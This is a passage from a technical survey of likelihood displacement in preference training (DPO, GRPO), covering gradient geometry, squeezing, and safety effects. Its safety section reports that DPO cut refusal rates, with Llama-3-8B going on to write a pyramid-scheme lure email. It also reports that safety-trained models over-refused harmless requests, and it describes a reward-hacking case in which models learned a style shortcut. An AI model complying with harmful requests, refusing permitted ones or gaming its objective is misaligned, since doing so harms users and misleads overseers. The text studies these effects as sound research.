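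The researchers tested the theory on GPT-2, using the sentiment labels described earlier. As predicted, a longer shared ending produced a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. The gradients of the two answers soon pointed in opposing directions when each answer was a single label, but in similar directions when the labels were followed by a shared ending, and more so when that ending was longer. For individual tokens, the inner product of the gradients was negative between "positive" and "negative" but much higher between identical words, in some cases close to the maximum. The inner product for whole answers can therefore be large even though it is negative for the words that differ. *GAW-PO* (2026) uses this observation in a training method that protects tokens in the dispreferred answer whose gradients align with those of preferred answers.

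In the GPT-2 experiment with shared endings, the preferred answer's probability fell even though the measured inner products satisfied the condition under which it should have risen. The researchers suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose. The equations describe one plain gradient step on one pair, whereas real training takes many steps on batches of pairs, usually with an optimiser such as Adam that rescales the gradient. The size of the inner product is therefore better evidence of how strong the drag is than of whether the preferred answer's probability will fall.

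### The geometry of the model's internal vectors

Razin and colleagues trace the overlap to the vectors inside the model. They treat the hidden embedding for each piece of text as a free parameter, which training can move directly, and they study the limit of very small steps. In the simplest case, training uses one prompt and each response is a single token. Let $W_z$ be the output vector of token $z$, that is, its row in the matrix that turns hidden embeddings into logits. Write $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the probabilities of the two tokens, $p_z$ for that of any other token $z$, and $W^+$ and $W^-$ for the output vectors of the pair. The log probability of the preferred token changes at a rate proportional to

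$$m-(1-p^++p^-)\,\langle W^+,W^-\rangle-\sum_{z\neq y^+,y^-}p_z\,\langle W_z,\,W^+-W^-\rangle$$

where $m$ is a lift that is never negative:

$$m=(1-p^+)\lVert W^+\rVert^2+p^-\lVert W^-\rVert^2+(1-p^++p^-)\lVert h\rVert^2$$

Their Theorem 1 gives two effects that push down the preferred token's probability. The first is the alignment of the preferred and dispreferred tokens' output vectors, $\langle W^+,W^-\rangle$, which tends to be large when the tokens are similar in meaning. The second comes from other tokens. Training moves the hidden embedding in the direction $W^+-W^-$, which also raises the logits of other tokens whose vectors point that way. The more probable these tokens already are, the more they reduce the preferred token's probability.

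Suppose the preferred token has the vector (2, 0), the dispreferred token has (4, 2), all other tokens have vectors of zero, and $\lVert h\rVert^2$ is 1. If the preferred token has a probability of 0.4 and the dispreferred token 0.5, the lift is 13.5 and the drag is 8.8, so the preferred token gains probability. If the vectors and the preferred token's probability stay the same but the dispreferred token has only 0.1, the lift is 5.1 and the drag is 5.6, so the preferred token loses probability. While the dispreferred token is likely, pushing it down frees much probability for the preferred token. When it has little probability left to free, lowering its log probability still reduces the loss, but also makes the preferred token less likely. Real vectors also move during training, but the example shows how a single token can rise and then fall, as "Yes" did in OLMo-1B.

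Displacement on a single-token pair occurs only if the hidden embedding $h$ moves. Razin and colleagues prove that if $h$ stays fixed and training changes only the output matrix, the preferred token never loses probability. This agrees with the simplified model in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. It also means that the squeezing effect, a tendency of probability to move into outputs that are already likely, cannot explain displacement by itself, because researchers derived that effect with a fixed embedding.

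For longer answers, hidden embeddings matter in a second way. Let $h_k^+$ be the embedding from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the preferred response, and $h_k^-$ the same for the dispreferred response. According to Theorem 3, the preferred response falls faster, or rises more slowly, the larger this quantity is:

$$\sum_{k,k'}\alpha^-_{k,k'}\,\langle h^+_k,h^-_{k'}\rangle-\sum_{k,k'}\alpha^+_{k,k'}\,\langle h^+_k,h^+_{k'}\rangle$$

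The coefficients $\alpha$ lie between −2 and 2 and depend on the model's next-token probabilities. They were mostly positive in the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues examined. Setting them all to one gives the CHES score. The first sum is the inner product of the two responses' gradients with respect to the output matrix, and the second is the squared length of the preferred response's gradient. Theorem 3 therefore contains the comparison $\langle g^+,g^-\rangle-\lVert g^+\rVert^2$ from the one-step equations, written out for one part of the network, so gradient entanglement and embedding geometry are the same explanation at two levels of detail.

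The formula also explains why a pair tends to score as more similar when its dispreferred answer is longer. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between the hidden embeddings of different responses were positive, so extra terms usually increase a sum. A preferred answer of 100 tokens and a dispreferred answer of 200 give 20,000 terms in the first sum but only 10,000 in the second. In the pairs that Razin and colleagues' measure ranked as most similar, the dispreferred answer was often the longer one.

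The theorems assume that hidden embeddings can move independently, but in a real model the same layers compute all of them, so changing the embedding for one piece of text also changes those for others. The theorems omit this overlap, which could deepen or offset the fall in probability. They also give the rate of change at one instant, not the result of a whole training run, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge. The CHES score comes from this theory, so its success on UltraFeedback suggests that the simplification keeps much of what matters. Still, *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* describes the theory of displacement as only partly understood.

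### The effect of the other pairs

The equations so far cover one pair at a time, but a response may appear in several comparisons. For this case, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, compare two probabilities. A response's true winning probability is how often people would prefer it to the responses that the data pair it with. Its model-implied winning probability is how often it would win if the model's implicit rewards were correct. By their theorem, a DPO step raises the response's probability if the true winning probability exceeds the implied one, and lowers it if the implied one is higher.

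When training starts from the reference model, all implicit rewards are zero, so every implied winning probability is 50%. If people prefer a response 70% of the time, training therefore makes the model more likely to produce it at first. If the implied winning probability later overshoots to 80%, training makes the model less likely to produce the response again. This decrease corrects the model's overconfidence and is not a flaw in the method.

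But the theorem cannot explain displacement in data where each response appears only once. In such data, the preferred response has won all of its comparisons and the implied figure is always below 100%, so the theorem predicts a rise at every step. The single-token experiments contradict this. The proof assumes that each response's probability changes only through its own gradient, which amounts to setting $\langle g^+,g^-\rangle$ to zero. The theorem also implies that responses outside the data keep their probability, which cannot be exactly true because probabilities must sum to one. It describes how the loss pushes probabilities on average, without the side effects of shared parameters.

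Kim and colleagues saw those side effects in an experiment with GPT-4o's answers to 64 prompts. One training step on a single pair made the preferred answer more likely and the dispreferred answer less likely. It also made a paraphrase of the preferred answer more likely and hardly changed the probability of an unrelated answer. After one step on all the pairs together, many preferred answers had lost probability. Kim and colleagues suggest that the update for one pair also affects similar answers in other pairs, which they call semantic spillover. Razin and colleagues did find drops on single pairs, but most came after an initial rise, and Kim and colleagues measured only one step, so the two results are compatible.

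The change in a preferred response's probability includes the inner product of that response's gradient with the update from every other pair in the batch. Razin and colleagues work this out for single-token answers. A preferred answer loses probability if it is the dispreferred answer to another prompt, but it can also lose probability when the pairs don't contradict each other. Suppose "Yes" is the preferred answer to one prompt, and the pair for another prompt prefers "Sure" over "Never". If the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.25 on the first prompt and "Never" only 0.05, training on the second pair lowers the probability of "Yes" on the first. This effect is stronger when the prompts' hidden embeddings are more closely aligned, and in the Persona data the inner products between these embeddings were all positive.

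### Rival explanations

Researchers have also blamed small edit distances, limited capacity, earlier fine-tuning and the way the data was sampled. As Chen and colleagues observe, several groups attribute displacement to pairs of similar answers but measure similarity differently. Pal and colleagues counted edits. A small edit distance is best understood as one way to get a large inner product. The analysis of shared endings supports their explanation for answers that differ in a word or two, because the many identical tokens then dominate the inner product. Edit distance is a poor guide for other pairs, since two answers can have few words in common and still produce similar hidden embeddings. This is probably why it failed to predict displacement on UltraFeedback.

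The case for limited capacity is weaker. *LeanPO* (2025) lists it as a primary cause, along with interference between training examples and a poor starting point from SFT, but the single-token drops in Llama-3-8B count against giving capacity that role. A larger network may have more room to keep the gradients of different answers apart, so capacity may affect how much probability the preferred answer loses. In the equations, however, the loss can occur without a shortage of capacity. Interference between examples, which is gradient entanglement across pairs, is much better supported.

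The argument from earlier fine-tuning, which *From r to Q* made, rests on an identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta\big)\le 0$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is never negative. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) cites work that concludes from this that DPO inevitably lowers the probability of the preferred response. That does not follow. The average covers everything the reference model might say, including dispreferred answers. Take the earlier example in which the preferred answer rises from 0.40 to 0.80, the dispreferred answer falls from 0.20 to 0.08, and all others fall from 0.40 to 0.12 in equal proportion. The average change is −0.39, although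 the preferred answer has doubled in probability.

The argument is stronger after SFT on the preferred answers, and gradient entanglement supports the same conclusion. SFT makes the preferred answer likely, which shrinks its gradient and weakens the upward push on its probability, while the dispreferred answer's gradient may stay large. This would explain why Razin and colleagues usually found smaller drops in models trained without SFT, and it fits the conclusion of *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) that DPO is highly sensitive to the model it starts from.

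The choice of which responses to sample for the preference data affects how far the DPO loss allows their probabilities to fall. Kim and colleagues show that the loss of any model that minimises it stays the same if the probabilities of all the responses in the data for a prompt are multiplied by the same factor and the remaining probability goes to responses outside the data. If the data contain two answers with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.20, a factor of 0.1 reduces them to 0.04 and 0.02, leaving 0.94 for other responses. If the data covered every possible response, the factor would have to be one. Narrow data therefore permit a large shift, but the gradients determine whether training moves towards it.

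On-policy data help with coverage because they contain answers the model is likely to give. But two answers from the same model may be very similar, which increases the overlap between their gradients. Displacement can therefore still occur when the answers are sampled from the model being trained, as the results in *AIPO* show.

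## Where does the lost probability go?

Likelihood displacement tends to move probability to outputs that were already likely, or to outputs whose vectors inside the network point away from the dispreferred answer. Ren and Sutherland (2025) analysed the first tendency in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, and Razin and colleagues analysed the second. The two tendencies arise in different parts of the same training step and can favour different answers.

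### A training step in three parts

Ren and Sutherland study how a training step on one piece of text changes the model's predictions after another. Let $u$ be the text on which the step trains, and $o$ the text after which one observes the next-token probabilities. For a small step with learning rate $\eta$, the log probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary change by about

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid o)\approx-\eta\,A(o)\,K(o,u)\,G(u)$$

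$G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, with one entry per token. If SFT trains on token $y$ after text $u$, then $G=p-e_y$, where $p$ lists the model's probabilities for the next token and $e_y$ has a 1 for $y$ and a 0 for every other token. Because of the minus sign in the formula, the step raises the logit of $y$ and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's probability.

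$K$ is a similarity measure that multiplies the gradients of the logits after $o$ by those after $u$. It passes on much of the push if the network processes the two texts similarly, and little if it does not. $A$ is the softmax normalisation. It subtracts the probability-weighted average logit change from each token's change, because only differences between logits affect the probabilities.

Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with a small network that learns to read handwritten digits. A training step on an image of a 4 raises the probability of the label "4" for other images of 4s and for 9s that look similar. For images that look different, $K$ is small and the predictions barely change.

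A DPO step combines an SFT-like push toward the preferred answer with a similar push away from the dispreferred one. The inner products in the earlier one-step equations combine all three parts into one number. Keeping the parts separate lets us work out which tokens gain probability.

The analysis assumes that the relative similarity between texts stays fairly stable during training. Ren and Sutherland checked this directly for the digit network. For language models, calculating $K$ would have taken too much compute, so they tracked a lower bound on its size.

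### The squeezing effect

To isolate the reversed push, Ren and Sutherland analyse a simple classifier (logistic regression) in which the hidden embedding $h$ stays fixed and training changes only the output matrix. They observe the same input on which the step trains, so similarity reduces to one number, the squared length of $h$. A step that lowers the probability of token $y$ then changes the logits by

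$$\Delta z=s\,(p-e_y),\qquad s=\eta\lVert h\rVert^2$$

The logit of $y$ falls by $s(1-p_y)$. Every other logit rises by $s$ times that token's probability, so the logits of likely tokens rise more than those of unlikely ones.

Suppose that four tokens, A to D, have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and that a gradient step of size 1 lowers the log-probability of D. The logits change by +0.70, +0.20, +0.09 and −0.99. After the softmax, A rises to 0.803, while B and C fall to 0.139 and 0.056, even though the loss does not directly involve either. D loses only 0.008, so most of A's gain of 0.103 comes from B and C, which is known as the squeezing effect.

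B and C lose probability because the gradient raises A's logit by more than theirs. If the step lowered D's logit by 0.99 and left the other logits unchanged, normalisation would raise the probabilities of A, B and C by about 0.6% each in relative terms. The table compares the step with one of the same size that lowers A, the most likely token.

| Token | Start | After lowering D | After lowering A |
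|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.803 | 0.595 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

When a small step lowers the probability of token $y$, another token gains probability if its own probability exceeds $\sum_j p_j^2-p_y$. The sum of squares is 0.538 in this example. If D is lowered, the threshold is 0.528, which only A exceeds. If A is lowered, the threshold is negative, so all the other tokens gain.

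Ren and Sutherland prove that, for this classifier, the penalised token loses probability and the most likely of the other tokens gains some, whatever the starting probabilities. They also prove that if all tokens start out equally likely, the freed probability spreads evenly. They describe other patterns only as trends: likely tokens tend to gain and unlikely ones to lose, and the effect grows when the distribution is peaked or the penalised token is already rare. Their list of guarantees includes the claim that the freed probability goes largely to the most likely token, but the proof shows only that this token gains something. With 50 equally likely tokens, for example, each of the other 49 gets just 1/49 of the freed probability.

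Ren and Sutherland showed the trends in a simulation with 50 classes. The classifier started with fairly high probabilities for classes 5 to 11 and low ones elsewhere. When they pushed down the probability of class 11, the most likely class, it moved to classes 6, 9 and 10. When they pushed down class 42, which had a probability of about 0.00001, class 11 gained probability and all the others lost it, including classes 6, 9 and 10. The pattern was even clearer with 1,000 classes, and a language model's vocabulary usually has more than 50,000 tokens.

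This suggests that off-policy data should cause more squeezing than on-policy data. A dispreferred answer from another source often contains tokens that the model would rarely produce, as with D in the example. An answer sampled from the model consists mostly of likely tokens, and making those tokens less likely spreads the lost probability more widely.

### Looking for the missing probability

Ren and Sutherland tested these ideas on Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They took 5,000 training pairs each from UltraFeedback and Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless answers. For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked the log probabilities of many kinds of response during training, including the two answers in each pair, ChatGPT's rephrasings of both, answers to other prompts, random English sentences and shuffled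 words.

During SFT, the preferred answer's probability rose steadily. The probability of its rephrasings rose a little and then fell, while that of the shuffled words fell from the start. Preferred answers to other training prompts also kept becoming more likely. Ren and Sutherland suggest this could lead a model to answer one question with facts or phrases from the answer to another.

Under off-policy DPO, almost every tracked response lost probability, although the preferred answer often gained some first. Rephrasings of the preferred answer fell faster than the preferred answer itself but more slowly than rephrasings of the dispreferred one, which fits the similarity term. Shuffled words resemble neither answer, so similarity does not explain why they fell much faster than they had during SFT at the same learning rate. Squeezing explains this because it lowers the probability of almost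 everything except the most likely tokens.

To find out what had gained probability, Ren and Sutherland took the model's most likely next token at each position of the preferred answer and added up their log probabilities. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The preferred answer's log probability rose less during SFT, from −130 to −90.

In what Ren and Sutherland call a greedy response, each token is the likeliest one to follow the preferred answer's actual words, rather than the greedy tokens before it. The model would not write this sequence, which may not even be grammatical. The total measures how peaked the next-token probabilities are. For a 100-token answer, the rise would take the top token's typical probability from 0.32 to 0.53.

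The result is good evidence of squeezing at the level of tokens, but it does not identify a complete answer that received the lost probability. The tracked responses also could not have supplied much of that probability. A response with a log probability of −120 has a probability of about $10^{-52}$, so its fall frees almost none.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025), a doctoral thesis that extends this work, reports that the most likely tokens also gained probability when they followed random words instead of the preferred answer. The peaking therefore spread well beyond the training text. It was also stronger after longer SFT, as the theory predicts, since SFT makes the distribution more peaked and the dispreferred answers less likely. This result alone cannot distinguish squeezing from gradient entanglement, because longer SFT also weakens the upward push on the preferred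 answer. Ren also ran a more specific test, fine-tuning on both answers before DPO to make the dispreferred answers more likely. The most likely tokens then gained probability more slowly.

Peaked distributions may also make a model repeat itself. Ren's examples of text from DPO-trained models include one with repeated thanks to the user and another that repeats "What if it makes you" with different endings.

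### How the opposite answer can gain

Squeezing cannot explain why OLMo-1B moved towards "Yes" when Razin and colleagues trained it to prefer "No" over "Never". In that experiment, the upward and downward pushes applied to the same prompt and the same position. The probabilities in the two pushes then cancel:

$$(p-e_{y^+})-(p-e_{y^-})=e_{y^-}-e_{y^+}$$

The update to the output matrix therefore raises the preferred token's logit, lowers the dispreferred token's and leaves the others unchanged. In the four-token example, a step of size 1 that raises C's logit and lowers D's increases C's probability from 0.09 to 0.213, while A, the most likely token, now falls from 0.70 to 0.610.

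The other logits change only because the hidden embedding moves. Razin and colleagues' Theorem 2 describes the result for training on a single pair of one-token answers. The log probability of any other token $z$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)=c\,\langle W_z,\,W^+-W^-\rangle+b$$

where $W_z$, $W^+$ and $W^-$ are output vectors, as before. The numbers $c$ (which is positive) and $b$ are the same for every $z$. The tokens that gain most in log probability are therefore those whose vectors align best with the difference $W^+-W^-$, which can point in a very different direction from $W^+$.

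In a simplified example, the first entry of a token's output vector reflects how well the token works as a one-word answer, and the second reflects how strongly it expresses agreement. "No" is (3, −1), "Never" is (2, −3) and "Yes" is (3, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, 2), which points towards agreement because "Never" rejects the statement more strongly. The inner product with this difference is 5 for "Yes" and 1 for another spelling of "No" with the same vector. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" therefore favours "Yes" over a harmless variant of the preferred answer.

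In this example, the difference is almost at right angles to the vector for "No". Razin and colleagues found that in real models, too, the difference often has a large component at right angles to the preferred token's vector. Because output vectors partly encode meaning, this component explains how probability can move to words with unrelated or opposite meanings.

The theorem gives relative gains, however, so a token with an initial probability of one in a million can become a hundred times more likely and still hardly ever appear. The tokens that become dominant must be well aligned and also reasonably likely to begin with.

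### When the two explanations disagree

For one-token pairs, only the alignment of vectors matters, because squeezing cancels. Ren points out that in longer answers the cancellation weakens once the two answers diverge, because the pushes on the two answers then apply after different text. If one answer begins "I think" and the other "I don't believe", the model predicts the third word of each from a different context. From there on, pushing down the dispreferred answer can squeeze probability into the most likely tokens.

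Ren tested this in a toy model with 16 tokens and fixed random embeddings, in which each token depended only on the one before. The preferred and dispreferred sequences were random and equally long. Training on the preferred sequences alone made the predictions flatter, because each step raised the probability of a different token. Training on both made them more peaked, even though the upward and downward pushes were equally strong. Squeezing can therefore build up over a sequence even in paired training. In unlearning by gradient ascent, the forget set provides no upward push to offset the squeezing, so a likely paraphrase of the target could become more probable.

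Where squeezing does operate, it and the vectors can favour different tokens. In the earlier example with vectors for "No", "Yes" and "Never", suppose the probabilities are 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, and training pushes down "Never" without raising anything else. The update to the output matrix favours "No", the likeliest token. The update to the embedding moves $h$ away from the vector for "Never" and towards the average output vector, and this favours "Yes".

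The embedding that gives these probabilities is about (5.8, −0.7). Its squared length of 34 makes the effect of the output matrix larger, so for a small step "No" gains and "Yes" loses. Doubling all the output vectors and halving the embedding leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the same push then makes "Yes" gain and "No" lose. Predicting which token will gain therefore requires knowing the vectors as well as the starting probabilities, and in a real network, how far each layer moves.

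Ren and Sutherland regard their results as compatible with those of Razin and colleagues and leave a detailed comparison to later work. Razin and colleagues extend their theory to whole responses, where a response's gain in probability depends on how its hidden embeddings align with those of both answers in the pair. They acknowledge that this makes it hard to say in general which kinds of response will gain. For ordinary long answers, then, the theories identify what moves probability but do not predict whether it will go to a good answer or a bad one.

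### Reinforcement learning on right and wrong answers

Training for mathematical reasoning also pushes some answers down. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, the model samples a group of answers to each question and a program checks them. A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The algorithm converts each reward $R_i$ into an advantage,

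$$a_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the group. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one, with a limit on how much each update can gain by changing them. If two answers out of eight are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

Ren describes 2025 work with Deng and colleagues on what they call lazy likelihood displacement, in which GRPO raises the probability of right answers too little or even lowers it. They sampled eight answers to each of 40 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, and made a single large update. When they repeated the update without the wrong answers, the right answers to most questions gained considerably more probability than before.

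The proposed cause is close to gradient entanglement. A wrong answer can contain many correct steps. For example, one wrong answer to the question of how many primes below 30 are odd still lists the primes correctly. Penalising the whole answer also lowers the probability of that list, which the right answers need.

To find the tokens responsible, Ren and colleagues multiply the inner product of two tokens' hidden embeddings by the inner product of their $G$ vectors. A high score means that penalising one token will also lower the probability of the other. On 100 questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, the highest-scoring questions overlapped much more than a random ranking would with those where right answers gained the least probability. Lazy displacement is therefore at least partly predictable before training, though the single-update experiment does not show how much it matters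 over a full run.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, connect GRPO to squeezing instead. They argue that making unlikely wrong answers even less likely concentrates probability on the answers that already dominate, so the model explores fewer alternatives. They measure exploration with Pass@128, the percentage of questions for which at least one of 128 sampled answers is right.

The results depend on model size. After GRPO on 3,000 questions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored lower than before on four of five competition benchmarks, with the largest drop from 40.0 to 23.3. The 7-billion-parameter version improved on all five. Huo and colleagues suggest that the smaller model starts with a more peaked distribution, which makes the squeezing worse.

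The SPS method alternates GRPO with supervised training on the model's own sampled answers, favouring the less likely ones. With 3,000 questions, the small model scored as well as or better than it did with GRPO on all five benchmarks. With 5,000 questions, the larger model scored worse than it did with GRPO on three of the five. Scores change in steps of 3.3 points, or one question in 30, so many of the differences amount to a few questions.

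Huo and colleagues' most direct measure of squeezing is the average log probability of the answers the model gives when it always picks the likeliest next token. GRPO raised this average from −124.3 to −122.4 on AIME 2024 and from −120.7 to −115.0 on AIME 2025. SPS left it almost unchanged on AIME 2024, at −124.3, but raised it as much as GRPO did on AIME 2025, to −115.0. This is modest evidence that GRPO concentrates probability and mixed evidence that SPS prevents it from doing so.

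These figures also don't show that the penalties on wrong answers cause the concentration. GRPO rewards right answers that the model has sampled, and the model samples likely answers most often, so the rewards could also concentrate the distribution.

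## When does the shift make a model less safe?

Displacement makes a model less safe when the probability lost by preferred answers moves to harmful ones. In the best-documented case, Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and both then refused less often. Other groups have used DPO to make models much safer, in one case even though the preferred answers lost probability. The effect on safety depends largely on which preferred and rejected answers are paired in training.

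### The refusal experiment

The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests for testing whether models refuse. Razin and colleagues started with its 450 basic prompts, dropped 15 that had no human-labelled answers for comparison, and split the rest into about 370 for training and 65 for testing. The models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already refused most of these requests, so the experiment resembled developers trying to improve a model's safety further.

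Each model wrote two answers to every prompt. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal, and refusals always counted as better. If both answers had the same label, the reward model PairRM chose the preferred one, though choosing at random gave similar results. Each model was then trained with DPO for one pass over the data, which took about twelve updates.

The loss fell, but the refusal rate on the training prompts also fell, from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on the test prompts. The mean log probability of the preferred answers fell by 59.2 for Gemma and 48.1 for Llama. In a 40-token refusal, a fall of 48 makes each token less than a third as likely on average.

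Before training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct twice declined to write an email luring retired women into a healthcare pyramid scheme. After DPO, it wrote the email. The refusal rate fell after training with either DPO or IPO. Developers sometimes accept fewer refusals to make a model more helpful, but this training aimed only at refusal.

### Why two refusals make a risky pair

For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Razin and colleagues compare these pairs to "No" and "Never" in their single-token experiment, where training made "Yes" more likely. Training on two refusals rewards whatever distinguishes the preferred one, such as a more specific apology. Because both answers refuse, the decision to refuse largely cancels out of the difference between their internal vectors. Lowering the probability of the dispreferred refusal also tends to lower that of similar refusals, including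 the preferred one. In the pyramid scheme example, both refusals ended with the same offer of other help, and shared endings are a known cause of displacement.

In the earlier numerical example, training lowered the probability of the preferred answer from 0.40 to 0.20 and that of the dispreferred answer from 0.20 to 0.02, while the combined probability of all other answers rose from 0.40 to 0.78. Suppose the prompt is unsafe and the model initially refuses it 80% of the time.

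If both answers in the preference pair are refusals, the other answers are half refusals and half harmful replies. If both halves gain probability in proportion, the refusal rate falls to 61%. If the dispreferred answer is instead the model's only harmful reply, all the other answers are refusals, and the refusal rate rises to 98%. The preferred answer's drop in probability and the DPO loss are the same in both cases.

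When Razin and colleagues trained the models separately on pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals, refusal rates dropped in both cases, as they had on the full dataset. The drop is less surprising for pairs of two non-refusals, because nothing in them favours refusing.

### Changing the pairs or the loss

Razin and colleagues compared four training conditions. The first used the original pairs, and the second added a supervised term to the loss, which directly rewards a higher probability for the preferred answer. The third replaced the pairs with "gold" ones from SORRY-Bench, each with a refusal and a non-refusal that human raters had labelled. The fourth kept only the 5% of original pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted so that the filter would not simply select pairs by answer length.

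| Training condition | Preferred log probability, Gemma-2B-IT | Preferred log probability, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| Original pairs with supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| Gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| Lowest 5% by CHES score | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the supervised term |

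In the last row, filtering raised the refusal rate even though the preferred answers still lost much of their probability, so it did not work by stopping displacement. It probably changed where the probability went. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tend to have low scores, and training on them makes harmful replies less likely, as in the second case of the numerical example. The change in the preferred answer's log probability is therefore a poor guide to safety by itself, because it was negative for both sets of pairs, while the refusal rate fell with the original pairs and rose with the filtered ones.

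Filtering also discarded most of the data. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but beyond that refusal rates dropped again. Chen and colleagues object that the discarded pairs may contain useful information about which answer is better. Most of the harmful pairs had two answers of the same type, so a developer who has refusal labels might get much of the benefit by removing such pairs, without calculating any scores.

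The comparison has some weaknesses. Five per cent of the training set is about 18 pairs, which fit into a single batch, so under the settings that Razin and colleagues describe, the filtered run made one update and the full run made about twelve. Less training could explain a smaller fall in refusals, but not a rise. A fifth condition that trained on a random 5% of the pairs would have been useful. The gold runs also used a learning rate one-fifth of that used in the other runs.

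### Evidence from other models and safety data

The original study used two fairly small models and one benchmark, and trained only on refusal. Developers usually mix safety pairs with many more ordinary ones, which might weaken or strengthen the effect. Razin and colleagues also chose the largest learning rate at which the loss still fell, 50 times the rate in their UltraFeedback experiments, so a lower rate might have done less damage. They do not claim that such failures always happen. In 2026, Chen and colleagues still illustrated the danger with one of the original Gemma-2B-IT examples.

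The most relevant later evidence suggests the opposite. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained eight open base models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, first using SFT to teach them to follow instructions and then running DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels answers as safe or unsafe. They plotted the likelihood of the preferred answers for Gemma-2-9B, and it fell markedly during DPO. The table shows how that model and Llama-3.1-8B changed. Attack success is the percentage of harmful requests that produced an unsafe answer, and over-refusal is the percentage of harmless requests that the model refused.

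| Measure | Gemma-2-9B, SFT to DPO | Llama-3.1-8B, SFT to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success on SORRY-Bench | 38.3% to 5.6% | 40.8% to 2.8% |
| Over-refusal on OR-Bench | 2.0% to 11.1% | 1.9% to 29.9% |
| Answer quality on Arena-Hard, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 to 2.89 | 4.14 to 3.77 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 64.3% to 58.1% | 57.6% to 52.3% |

Gemma-2-9B became far safer on the same benchmark that Razin and colleagues used, even though the preferred answers lost probability. The two results are compatible because the models started from very different points. Cherednichenko and Klypa's models answered about 40% of the harmful requests before DPO, and their training data typically paired a safe answer with an unsafe one. In that setting, lowering the probability of the unsafe answer makes refusals more likely in general.

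However, the models refused too often. When a user asked the DPO-trained Mistral model how to make a harmless virtual virus for teaching, it refused in two sentences and then repeated them. Cherednichenko and Klypa list displacement among the reasons for the lower quality. Their own method, which penalises drift from the reference model more directly, reduced Gemma-2-9B's over-refusal to 3.3% but left attack success at 15.5%. The method also changes how the loss weights each pair, so the result does not isolate the effect of displacement. A model could also learn to refuse too often without any displacement.

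Making the two answers more different does not guarantee safety either. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on several sets of preference pairs, all built from the same 10,000 safety prompts. The safest models learned from their own answers, with a reward model picking the best and worst of several. The least safe learned from pairs that set an answer from a stronger model, such as GPT-4o, against one of their own. The choice of pairs made almost no difference to performance on general tasks.

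Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to reward hacking, in which a model meets the training objective through a shortcut. With GPT-4o's answers, the DPO loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could easily tell the preferred answers from the dispreferred ones. The models had probably learned to recognise GPT-4o's style instead of what made an answer safe. The gold pairs from SORRY-Bench avoid this problem because both answers come from a varied pool of models, so style is a poor guide to which one is preferred. The two studies' findings are compatible if the answers in a pair need to differ in safety and little else.

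Preference training can also reduce refusals when the training isn't about safety. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports on DPO with general chat preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Refusal of unsafe prompts fell by 9.1 percentage points for models whose last stretch of pretraining used web text, and by 6.8 points for those that had seen safety-related text instead. The largest drops were on the unsafe prompts of XSTest, at 15.5 and 11.7 points respectively. Displacement may have contributed, but a simpler explanation is that people on such sites often prefer a helpful answer to a refusal, so the training may have rewarded compliance directly.

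### When the shift is harmless, and when it costs accuracy

Most requests have many good answers. A polite email has thousands of acceptable wordings, and if one becomes less likely, another can replace it without any loss to the user. This is probably why DPO can improve general instruction following despite displacement. In mathematics, a replacement is more likely to be wrong, because a problem may have many valid derivations but usually has only one correct final answer, and a single wrong step can spoil a solution.

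*Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes DPO as effective for chat but only marginally useful for mathematics. One cause it discusses, also seen in GRPO, is that penalising a whole wrong solution also penalises its correct steps. The paper's method, which weights each step by a score for how likely it is to be correct, consistently did better than DPO on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. This result is consistent with gradient entanglement, but accuracy scores do not measure whether DPO had made the correct solutions less likely.

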